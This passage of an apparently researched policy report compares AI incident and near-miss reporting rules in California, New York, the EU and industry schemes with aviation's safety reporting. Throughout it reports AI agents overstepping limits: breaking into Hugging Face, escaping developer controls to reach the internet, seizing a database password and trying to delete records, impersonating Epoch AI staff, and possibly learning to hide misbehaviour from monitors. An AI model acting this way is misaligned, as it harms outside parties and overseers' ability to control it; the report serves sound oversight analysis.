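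Officials have a better argument under the last condition, which requires the deception to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents were looking for the answers to a test, which is far from causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But they carried out a cyberattack while evading their developer's control, and the law lists both as routes to catastrophe. A reasonable official could have decided either way. METR and Redwood's analysis of the agents' behaviour also came out only in late August, after the hearing, and the law did not require the state to reconsider.

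The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the break-in after OpenAI and Hugging Face had made it public. The investigation was at his discretion, and the law has no provision that would prompt a similar one into a less publicized incident.

It is hard to tell how the threshold works in other cases. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check. The state's first annual summary of anonymised, combined information is due in January 2027.

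### Earlier bills would have covered more

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered some near misses. It would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in certain ways, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. He is probably right, provided that the break-in counted as evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The absence of injuries would not have been enough to exempt it.

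SB 1047 would also have required annual audits by outsiders. SB 53 once contained a similar requirement, to start in 2030, but legislators removed it to address opposition, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In February 2026, Wiener predicted that audits could return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). An annual audit might find incidents that a developer had overlooked, but it would not by itself require anyone to find out why a particular incident happened.

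In August, OpenAI called on California to require that models be monitored, during training and testing, for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security.

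OpenAI's proposal addresses how slowly developers noticed the incidents of 2026. Because it uses the word "could", the monitoring would also cover near misses. But in the wording Engadget quotes, OpenAI doesn't ask for a lower reporting threshold or a duty to investigate what the monitoring finds.

Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to fix that definition's threshold on its own initiative.

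### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version, like SB 1047, covered certain events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it is much closer to California's law. Its text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's law, so a near miss can again qualify only through the clause on deception.

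The deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours, and it starts differently. It runs from when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot delay the deadline by waiting for an internal investigation to finish. The limit for imminent danger is 24 hours, as in California.

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 11 August 2026 and told Australian officials about a month later. If the breach had been a critical safety incident and both California's and New York's laws had applied, California's reporting deadline would have been 26 August and New York's no later than 14 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach.

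A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened an online portal, and that large developers must register by 1 January and send quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Those summaries could mention near misses, but the reporting provisions don't require this. Large developers that fail to report an incident face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

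The reporting provisions do not require developers to investigate an incident or correct its causes. Large developers must again follow their own published frameworks. Reports are exempt from disclosure under the state's public records law, but the office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who enforces the act. From 2028 the office must publish an annual report, which may recommend changes to any part of the act. This gives New York a more natural occasion than California has to reconsider what counts as an incident.

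A stronger duty to investigate would need some agreement about what a good investigation contains. Matias and Zhang make this point in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), a response to the New York law. They argue that no standards exist for reporting or analysing AI incidents, and that disclosures will be unreliable without such standards. They also warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead incident investigators.

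*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, says that Illinois has adopted a framework inspired by SB 53. It also argues that California still needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### No general federal duty

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so no general federal rule requires a frontier developer to report or investigate an incident. Members of Congress have demanded key records about the Hugging Face break-in from OpenAI, with little success, according to Mission Local. One of them, Ro Khanna, has called for a federal AI safety institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding results. A 2024 House bill, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have had a federal agency study the need for voluntary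 reporting of AI incidents, but it never became law.

Federal action could also weaken the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that discouraged states from regulating AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it lets California accept reports made under a federal standard that is at least as strict.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable mechanisms for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

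### Which follow-up steps the laws require

In this table, the column on general-purpose models combines the AI Act with the voluntary code.

| Step | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the report | The national authority, which has seven days to take appropriate measures | The AI Office receives it; no fixed deadline for a review | The Office of Emergency Services | The new state office |
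| Investigate the causes | The provider, without delay | The developer, if it has signed the code | Nobody, unless a large developer's own framework promises it | Nobody, unless a large developer's own framework promises it |
| Correct them | The provider | The developer must report possible measures; the Commission can require action | Nobody, unless a large developer's own framework promises it | Nobody, unless a large developer's own framework promises it |
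| Check the follow-up | The national authority | The AI Office | The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its framework | The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its framework |
| Share what happened | The national authority notifies the Commission | No duty on the developer to publish its report | The Office of Emergency Services publishes an anonymised annual summary from 2027 | The new state office publishes an anonymised annual summary from 2028 |

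## How do voluntary AI reporting schemes compare with the aviation model?

Voluntary AI schemes have copied the confidentiality of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) more closely than the arrangements that made pilots trust it. None both sends reports to a neutral public body and promises reduced penalties to those who report. But some call for much more follow-up than ASRS does.

### Proposals since 2023

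*How to deal with an AI near-miss* (Shrishak, 2023) proposed that developers and users of AI systems report near misses through a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive scheme like aviation's. Existing collections of AI incidents relied on news coverage, which usually begins only after something has gone wrong.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues for combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from members of the public. ASRS has less need for public reports, because pilots and controllers see most of what goes wrong in the air. With AI, however, a job applicant whom a hiring system wrongly rejects may notice a problem that nobody at the company has seen.

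Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list seven choices a scheme's designer must make: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, how far the risk must have materialised, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report. Whether to include near misses and whether to follow them up are separate choices, so a scheme can accept near-miss reports without specifying whether anyone will follow them up.

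### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most detailed industry proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), from the Open Secure AI Alliance. The chipmaker Nvidia announced this coalition in July 2026, days after the Hugging Face break-in, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs it. The foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the draft for public comment on 4 August and credited it to contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other alliance members. SAFE was still a proposal in September, when the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments.

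According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report an AI system that enters or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Such probing may achieve nothing, so a near miss can be reportable. Members would also report "certain near misses" of other kinds.

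A mistaken belief that the target was a simulation would not excuse a member from reporting. This rule would cover Anthropic's test incidents, in which the models were wrongly told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

The draft sets a series of deadlines. Cybersecurity Dive supplies the 72-hour limit, and Axios the limit for remediation:

| Time limit | What a member would do |
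|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it |
| 90 days | Give an update on remediation |

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 11 August. If these limits run from discovery, a member in its position would have had to send SAFE a confidential report by 17 August and publish a preliminary one by 10 September. OpenAI's first message reached the Australian government on 10 September.

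But OpenAI does not belong to the alliance. Neither do Anthropic, Google or Meta, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). All four have disclosed unauthorised actions by their agents, so the scheme lacks several of the companies with the most to report. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said in October that hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. He also acknowledged that some companies would ask whether sharing with rivals was in their interest.

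Weatherford also gave a political reason for the alliance, saying Nvidia was trying to "get in front of this conversation" while the White House and Congress discussed new rules. SAFE may still be useful, but its sponsors have an interest in showing that industry can manage without a law.

### How far SAFE resembles ASRS

Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's model. He compared an agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, to a flight recorder. The comparison mixes two parts of aviation safety, because NTSB investigators use flight recorders and ASRS does not. The Linux Foundation describes ASRS as a way to learn from flight accidents, but accidents are among the few events ASRS excludes.

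SAFE would combine the confidentiality of ASRS with some of an investigator's work. Members would preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, permissions and credentials, and SAFE would look for failures that recur across incidents. The Linux Foundation envisages reviews that cover monitoring and human operations as well as the model. These reviews could therefore examine why staff missed an agent's misbehaviour, which the companies mostly left out of their published accounts of the 2026 incidents.

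Detailed records are useful for studying AI agents because, as Anthropic found, an agent's own account of what it believed can be misleading. But they also make confidentiality harder to protect. NASA can remove a pilot's name from a short narrative and keep most of the lesson. A full log of a break-in may reveal the developer, the victim and the weakness in the victim's system, and removing all three might leave little to study.

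The schemes also differ in who decides to report. A pilot can write to ASRS without asking the airline. SAFE would rely mainly on reports from organisations, so an engineer worried about a near miss might first have to convince a manager to report it.

SAFE's lessons could be easier to apply than those in *CALLBACK*, the ASRS bulletin. The draft envisages reusable tests, detection rules and model configurations. A pilot has to remember what a bulletin said, but a company could run a shared test to see whether its own agents make the same mistake. It could also rerun the test after a correction to help verify that the correction worked.

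Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, expects the most valuable reports to concern near misses. He says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that nobody publishes accounts of agents that probe a boundary and fail to get past it. Security teams already share details of software flaws, which have catalogue numbers and patches, but there is no catalogue number or patch for an agent's tendency to use any password it finds.

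### Federal guidance on control incidents

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also works on cybersecurity; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. The guidance calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, but it is not limited to systems more capable than people. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order told agencies to use the new term in official communications and in documents other than statutes.

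The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits, controls or security measures its operator has set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes a "control near-miss" as an event that did not become such an incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Neither definition requires harm, so an event that hurts nobody can be a full incident. In May, one of OpenAI's agents broke the company's controls by exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet. This was probably a control incident under the guidance, although in the ordinary sense it was at most a near miss. NSA (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly in its announcement, as significant actions "with real-world impacts". A developer who read only the announcement might not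 report harmless breaches like this one.

The definitions also cover the agent that tried to delete 40,000 customer records. The event was a control incident if the agent broke the limits of its task by taking the password for the live database, and a control near-miss if it did not. This classification doesn't depend on whether an engineer or a permission check stopped the command, whereas the AI Incident Database's editors would probably accept the event only if an engineer had stopped it.

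An action is not "uninstructed" if an attacker caused it, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. If hidden commands had caused the agent to delete the records, the event would fall outside the definition and be classed as an ordinary cyberattack. Staff may not know which kind of event occurred until they investigate, so a company that classifies the event before reporting it could report late.

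Organisations should first file any legally required reports, including cybersecurity reports to CISA. They should then voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA, explaining the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as any damage to computer systems.

A separate channel is useful because CISA's ordinary form suits reports of a human attacker better than reports of an AI agent that misreads its task. Its questions about what happened cover malicious software, deception of staff, hacking methods and disloyal insiders, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026). But the form takes only an estimated 30 minutes, and anyone who signs in can track the report and follow it up with CISA.

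The ten practices are tasks for the organisations that run the agents, and do not cover what NIST or the NSA would do with a near-miss report. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans further work on reporting and information sharing, and a community where organisations can exchange lessons. NIST is also considering whether to add harm from malfunctions and unintended actions to its main incident-response guidance, which organisations mostly use for cyberattacks.

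### Evidence, root causes and restarting

Most of the guidance on follow-up concerns what a developer should do before restarting its agents. The developer should keep the model's weights, its test environments and time-stamped logs that nobody can secretly alter, so that investigators can reconstruct what the agent did. It should also keep records of rejected actions and tool calls, which are often the only trace of a near miss because they show what an agent would have done if a safeguard had not stopped it.

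Investigators should look for the root cause and not only repair the weakness the agent exploited, according to *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), a summary on the Russian technology site iXBT. They should also find out whether similar agents have behaved the same way, have people verify the key facts, and cross-check those facts with models from a different family. A model from the same family might share the faults of the one under investigation.

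OpenAI's response to the outage on 4 July shows why the search for causes matters. Agents were on the internet again by the day after testing resumed. Under the guidance, OpenAI would have checked before restarting that its monitors, network restrictions and shutdown controls worked. It would also have confirmed that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agents' recorded actions.

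A replay tests only the behaviour that investigators already know about, and agents blocked from one route may look for another. The guidance partly allows for this by telling developers to design controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses. Before a restart, senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk, and the developer should record the decision and write a report on the incident.

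When an incident happens during training, the developer should take care that the fix does not teach the model to misbehave less visibly, a precaution with no obvious equivalent in aviation. For example, if a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it looking for passwords, the model may learn to stop looking or to look in ways the monitor does not catch, and alerts would fall either way.

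These steps are more demanding than anything in ASRS, but a developer can ignore them without breaking a rule. National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company has acted reasonably, and to influence contracts, insurance and lawsuits. That would give companies a reason to comply, but it might also make them more secretive. The guidance doesn't address legal privilege, the right to keep certain communications with lawyers out of court, according to National Law Review, which advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate. A company may then hesitate to share its findings in case it loses the privilege.

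In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that the guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents. The executive counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. The objection is partly unfair, because the guidance tells developers to notify victims and share timelines and transcripts with them. But victims also hold useful evidence. An agent may be able to tamper with its developer's monitoring, but it usually has less control over the logs of the system it enters.

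### Sharing among developers and in hospitals

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, includes developers that SAFE lacks. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information that the Forum handles: weaknesses in models, such as prompts that defeat their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Near misses are not a separate category. An agent's failed break-in could count as evidence of a dangerous capability, but an account of why nobody read the resulting alerts would not fit easily into any of the three.

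The Frontier Model Forum separates information sharing from incident reporting, which it defines as formally notifying an authority after an event. It takes no part in mandatory reporting, and it warns governments not to design sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger a reporting duty. The concern is reasonable, since engineers will tell a rival less if each message might start a legal deadline. But the separation also means a government may not hear about a near miss that several developers have discussed. Developers can brief officials voluntarily, and the Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) says these exchanges may be informal and shaped by mutual agreement.

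The Forum also warns against deadlines that leave too little time for thorough analysis. SAFE's draft largely avoids this problem because the first report can be brief and confidential, with more detail to follow. Such a report would have been easier to correct than Anthropic's first public account of its test incidents.

One health care scheme promises more follow-up than ASRS, whose analysts read every report but investigate none. ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, says it triages and investigates every submission to its reporting network, including near misses that involve AI. However, ECRI cannot order a hospital or manufacturer to correct a fault, and investigating every report is easier when there are fewer of them.

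ECRI also runs a patient safety organisation under a 2005 federal law, which generally keeps reports that hospitals prepare for such organisations confidential and out of court. The law is an important precedent for AI because it gives legal protection to reports sent to a private recipient, but no such law covers reports sent to SAFE.

### Who receives the reports?

| Scheme | Recipient | Protection | Who can learn from the reports | Follow-up |
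|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA, which has no enforcement power | Confidentiality, and a waiver of FAA penalties under set conditions | Anyone, through the database and *CALLBACK* | Alerts about some hazards; no investigation |
| SAFE (draft) | An industry exchange with governments as observers | Confidentiality, but no safe harbour | Members, and the public where SAFE publishes its findings | Joint analysis; members give an update on remediation within 90 days |
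| Federal guidance | Centres at NIST and the NSA | No safe harbour | The public, where the developer considers disclosure appropriate | The developer should find the cause and test its controls before restarting |
| Frontier Model Forum | Other developers, and governments by agreement | Private channels | Mainly participants | Each company decides |
| ECRI | A private non-profit | Federal privilege for reports that the 2005 law covers | Hospitals, and the public in part | ECRI says that it investigates every submission |

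SAFE differs most from ASRS in who receives the reports. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, criticizes this difference in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He once clipped the corner of controlled airspace in California because another transmission had drowned out part of a controller's instruction. He reported it to ASRS because NASA, which runs it, was a public body that could not impose penalties and had no commercial stake. SAFE's draft includes no such body and would let governments join only as "non-controlling observers".

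Accascina does not want industry to wait for governments, because private bodies build faster. SAFE's draft appeared 19 days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, while the federal guidance took three months. This supports him, although a draft is easier to produce than a working exchange. But he worries that early choices about what counts as an incident will be hard to change. He compares SAFE with the private management of internet addresses, which by his account took about twenty years to gain international legitimacy. He would therefore give public-interest institutions a part in designing SAFE's categories and distributing its lessons, but not access to confidential reports or a veto.

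He would also keep individual reports confidential but publish their lessons by default. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers, but it would not decide alone whether publication was safe. Publishing the lessons matters for near misses because the companies that most need them may not be members of the exchange.

A neutral recipient and a safe harbour might still not be enough. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, pointed out that controllers can see what aircraft do without a report, while an outside body would depend on AI companies to volunteer their evidence. A waiver is most useful to someone whose error the regulator can already see, like the Learjet captain in Boston. A developer whose agent tries and fails to enter a system may hold the only record of the attempt, so it has little to fear from staying silent. Accascina replied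 that SAFE would at least create a common record where none exists. But without some other way to detect near misses, that record would contain only those that companies had noticed and chosen to report.

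## Would compulsory follow-up improve safety or discourage reporting?

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies still decide for themselves how, when and what to report after an AI agent breaks out of a test. Compulsory follow-up would probably lead to more inquiries into the near misses that companies report. But it could also reduce reporting, because the person who notices a near miss may lose money or a legal defence once somebody investigates it.

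### The argument for a duty

A near miss can reveal as much about the cause of an error as an accident can, but people who escape harm by luck tend to feel safer afterwards. If follow-up is optional, those people, or managers who share their relief, decide whether to investigate. They will tend not to investigate events that were dangerous but looked harmless, and outsiders will rarely know enough to object. Compulsory follow-up would take the decision to investigate away from them.

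The weakest step in the argument is that feeling safe leads people not to investigate, because there is little direct evidence for it. A duty to investigate may also only move the bias to an earlier decision. Someone has to judge whether an event meets the threshold, and a person who feels relieved may judge that it doesn't. NASA's anomaly label had this weakness after the Atlantis foam strike. So either the threshold must not depend on how alarming an event felt, or someone independent must check how people apply it.

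### GovAI's seven recommendations

Zaheed Kara's September 2026 GovAI brief gives the fullest version of the argument as it applies to AI. The table pairs each of the brief's recommendations with a relevant event from 2026.

| Recommendation | Relevant event |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | OpenAI's staff saw an agent reach the internet in May, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in |
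| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The break-in happened during a test of hacking ability |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI limited the outside inquiry to one week in July, which left out the earlier warnings |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent acted | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible |
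| Specify what data developers must preserve | Anthropic's first reply to members of Congress did not say whether logs of unusual network traffic existed |
| Pilot safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports | OpenAI spent a month checking the Medicare breach before it told anyone in Australia |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI closed one route in early July, and agents were on the internet again the day after testing resumed |

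Kara sees some value in the voluntary inquiries of 2026, which produced concrete lessons, but argues that their narrow scope left important questions open. OpenAI notified the European authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, but European rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with one another.

Covering tests and internal use extends earlier thinking. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argued for a legal duty by comparing frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research, but its regime would begin only after deployment. Most of the unauthorised actions that developers disclosed in 2026 happened in tests.

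The effect of compulsory follow-up depends heavily on what "sufficiently serious" means. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no working criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination, and proposed a common set. The Carnegie Endowment's report, by Ziosi and twelve others, lists a similar question, how to triage incident information, among the choices California has yet to make in carrying out its law.

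### Why a witness might keep quiet

*Prevent or Report?*, a 2022 paper by Bakshi and Peura, offers an economic explanation for why people don't report near misses, without assuming that anyone is complacent. In its model, a firm relies on an agent, meaning an employee or contractor, to take precautions. The firm cannot observe how careful the agent is, so it has to give the agent an incentive to be careful. The agent also sees near misses that the firm doesn't. If the agent reports one, the firm can investigate, find the root cause and make the process safer.

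A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the agent may prefer not to. A contractor checks the valves on a chemical tank. Careful checks cost the contractor $200 a month in time and cut the chance of a leak that month from 15% to 5%. The firm can see leaks but not checks, and it cannot fine the contractor, so it pays a bonus for each month without a leak. Care raises the chance of earning the bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $2,000 to cover the $200:

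Expected bonus with careful checks: 0.95 × $2,000 = $1,900 a month

What the contractor keeps after the cost of checking: $1,900 − $200 = $1,700 a month

One day a valve sticks and then frees itself. If the contractor reports it, the firm will install an automatic valve that needs no checks and stop paying the bonus. With a year left on the contract, the contractor would lose 12 × $1,700, or $20,400, by reporting. A version of *Prevent or Report?* that treats the agent as a contractor describes the same motive not to report, because improvements replace effort that nobody can verify and the contractor's pay falls.

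The firm in this example would save $22,800 in expected bonuses, so it could afford to compensate the contractor if the new valve were cheap enough. But it would have to commit to this in advance, because once it knows about the valve, it has no further reason to pay.

Bakshi and Peura's other main result is that a firm may choose not to record near misses, even when the agent is willing to report them, and instead give the agent stronger incentives to be careful. A plausible reason is that a near miss can be evidence of carelessness as well as of faulty equipment, so a firm that promises never to hold a report against anyone gives up a way of rewarding care. If the agent doesn't report near misses or the firm doesn't record them, the flawed process remains in place and safety depends on people being careful around it.

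Levitt and Snyder (1997) concluded in *Is no news bad news?* that a firm can get honest early warnings at no extra cost only if it does not then intervene in a way that affects the result. If a manager warns that a project is in trouble and the firm sends a second team to rescue it, success no longer shows that the manager worked hard, so a bonus for success becomes a weaker incentive. This fits the experience of ASRS, which stays out of corrective action so that people will keep reporting. But a warning has little value if nobody may act on it, so a scheme with real follow-up should expect to offer reporters something in return for candour.

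These models imply that punishing people for the near miss itself encourages both care and concealment. Punishing concealment works better, but only if someone is likely to discover it. If the contractor's silence has a 5% chance of being discovered, the penalty must exceed $408,000 to outweigh the $20,400 that a report would cost. If inspections raise that chance to 25%, a penalty of just over $81,600 is enough. Rewarding reports avoids this problem, but a flat payment for every report encourages trivial ones.

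The same arithmetic applies to AI developers. California's maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, so a developer with a 5% chance of discovery faces an expected penalty of at most $50,000 for hiding one reportable event. Pausing the training of a frontier model could easily cost more. Making a report compulsory does not help a regulator detect what a developer hides. Bakshi and Peura consider remedies under both voluntary and mandatory reporting.

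However, people do not report only for money, and a lack of follow-up can also stop them from reporting. The hospital nurses who never heard what happened to their reports had come to doubt the value of sending them. Someone who reports a fault to get it fixed has more reason to report it if the recipient must act.

### Reporting rates after the rules changed

A compulsory scheme can greatly increase reporting if it also removes the main reason people stay silent. In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory in aviation and at the same time promised reporters confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Because Denmark made both changes together, we cannot tell from these figures how much each contributed.

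*Hazard and Near-Miss Reporting* (Bhattacharya, 2019) examines shipping companies that set quotas for near-miss reports or made reporting mandatory. The number of reports reportedly rose, but there were doubts about their quality and about whether anyone learned from them. A sailor required to report two near misses a month can meet the quota with minor hazards such as a loose handrail. A regulator that judged AI developers by how many near misses they reported would give them the same incentive to report trivial problems.

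Both cases concern a duty to report, and neither isolates the effect of a duty to investigate. Going by the model, a duty to investigate could be worse for reporting, because reporters fear the investigation and its consequences. Danish controllers had less to fear because the law protected them.

Some organisations publish accounts of incidents without being required to. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which Trajectory Labs, which evaluates AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for non-existent answers on the live website of the research group Epoch AI, tried to attack its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they twice returned to the real one. Nobody was harmed, and both organisations published accounts. Trajectory's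 account included the gap in oversight that arose when a manager went on medical leave.

Neely thinks that each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish. That is plausible, but this pressure exists only when a second party has noticed the event. The Philadelphia police, for example, did not know that an AI model had sent them a false tip until Anthropic told them.

### Reports as evidence in court

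A useful incident report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that this information could be just as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. OpenAI had published long accounts of such attacks, and other developers may conclude from the suit that they should write less down.

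One remedy is to extend the use immunity of ASRS to the courts. Nobody could then use a report against the company that filed it, but the logs, emails and witnesses behind the report would remain available. Reporting would leave the company little worse off, and its victims would keep their evidence.

The protection would be imperfect, because a plaintiff could use a report to work out which logs to ask for. Keeping the report confidential would solve that problem, but the public would learn less. California's promise also wouldn't bind an Australian court hearing a claim over the Medicare breach. And a safe harbour that covers everything would protect a company that knowingly ignored a warning, so the law would need exceptions like those in European aviation law.

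GovAI's recommendation to pilot safe harbours makes sense given how little anyone knows about their effect on AI companies. A frontier developer may worry less about a regulator's fines than about lawsuits and a fall in its share price, and a regulator cannot protect it from either.

### Routine paperwork and scarce expertise

Compulsory investigations can become routine, which is partly why England's health service abandoned its broad duty to investigate. Checking what investigations achieve helps more than setting a lower limit on their number. In Independent Australia's *AI near misses*, Gleb Tsipursky argues that the public record of an AI near miss should show who noticed, who acted and whether the fix worked. A company can fill in a form about causes without changing anything, but it will find it harder to fake a pass on a repeat of the test in which its agent misbehaved.

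The number of near misses is a separate problem, because large developers run agents continuously and no staff could keep up with a duty to investigate every blocked action. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) would leave near misses to voluntary sharing, and warns that mixing such sharing with formal incident reporting can produce mechanisms too broad to act on. But voluntary sharing doesn't require anyone to investigate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* discusses setting a threshold for mandatory reports and keeping voluntary channels for the rest. That would limit the workload without excluding near misses, provided that potential harm counts toward the threshold.

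Developers also have most of the expertise, along with the models and the logs, so an outside investigator would need their help. The NTSB similarly needs engineers from aircraft manufacturers. It lets them contribute to the technical work but decides the probable cause itself, and an investigator of AI incidents could do the same.

Investigators find it harder to be independent when they depend on the developer for future work. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, CalMatters reports. An expert panel convened by California's governor recommended in November that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. But the pool of experts is small. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's report, one has since joined the state office that receives California's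 incident reports, one has joined Anthropic and one OpenAI.

### Findings that could help attackers

A full account of how an agent escaped its controls could help someone else's agent do the same. Investigators of software flaws usually handle this risk by waiting to publish until the owner has fixed the flaw. This also works when an agent exploits an ordinary software bug.

Waiting for a fix before publishing works less well when the weakness lies in the agent's behaviour, because a complete fix may never come. It would be better to give other developers the technical details in confidence and tell the public the lesson, for example that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways around their controls. A bill from Congressman Nathaniel Moran would protect sensitive and security-relevant information in reports to the Department of Commerce, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces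 AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. But secrecy also protects companies and officials from embarrassment, so somebody other than the company should decide what stays confidential.

### Who should owe the duty?

The developer is the most obvious candidate to investigate. The EU's code of practice already asks developers that sign it for a root-cause analysis after a serious incident, and GovAI would add a plan for fixing the failure. The developer's staff understand the system and can start the same day. However, they would be judging their own conduct, and outsiders can learn little from a general assurance. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had incident response programmes "across key areas of its operations" and was improving its procedures for AI safety incidents. Nobody could have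 predicted from that answer how its responders would handle the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in.

Requiring the recipient to follow up would stop reports from going unread. Moran's bill contains a limited version of this requirement. Developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days, including attempts to evade human oversight, so an event could qualify without causing harm. In the most serious cases, the Department of Commerce would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders. Notifying Congress doesn't establish a cause, but it makes a report harder for officials to ignore.

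California's panel proposed another limited version. Under its plan, described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state could order a developer to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its guidance. The panel would also widen incident reporting and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. But only an emergency order would trigger the duty to investigate, and few near misses are likely to prompt one. The recommendations need legislation to take effect.

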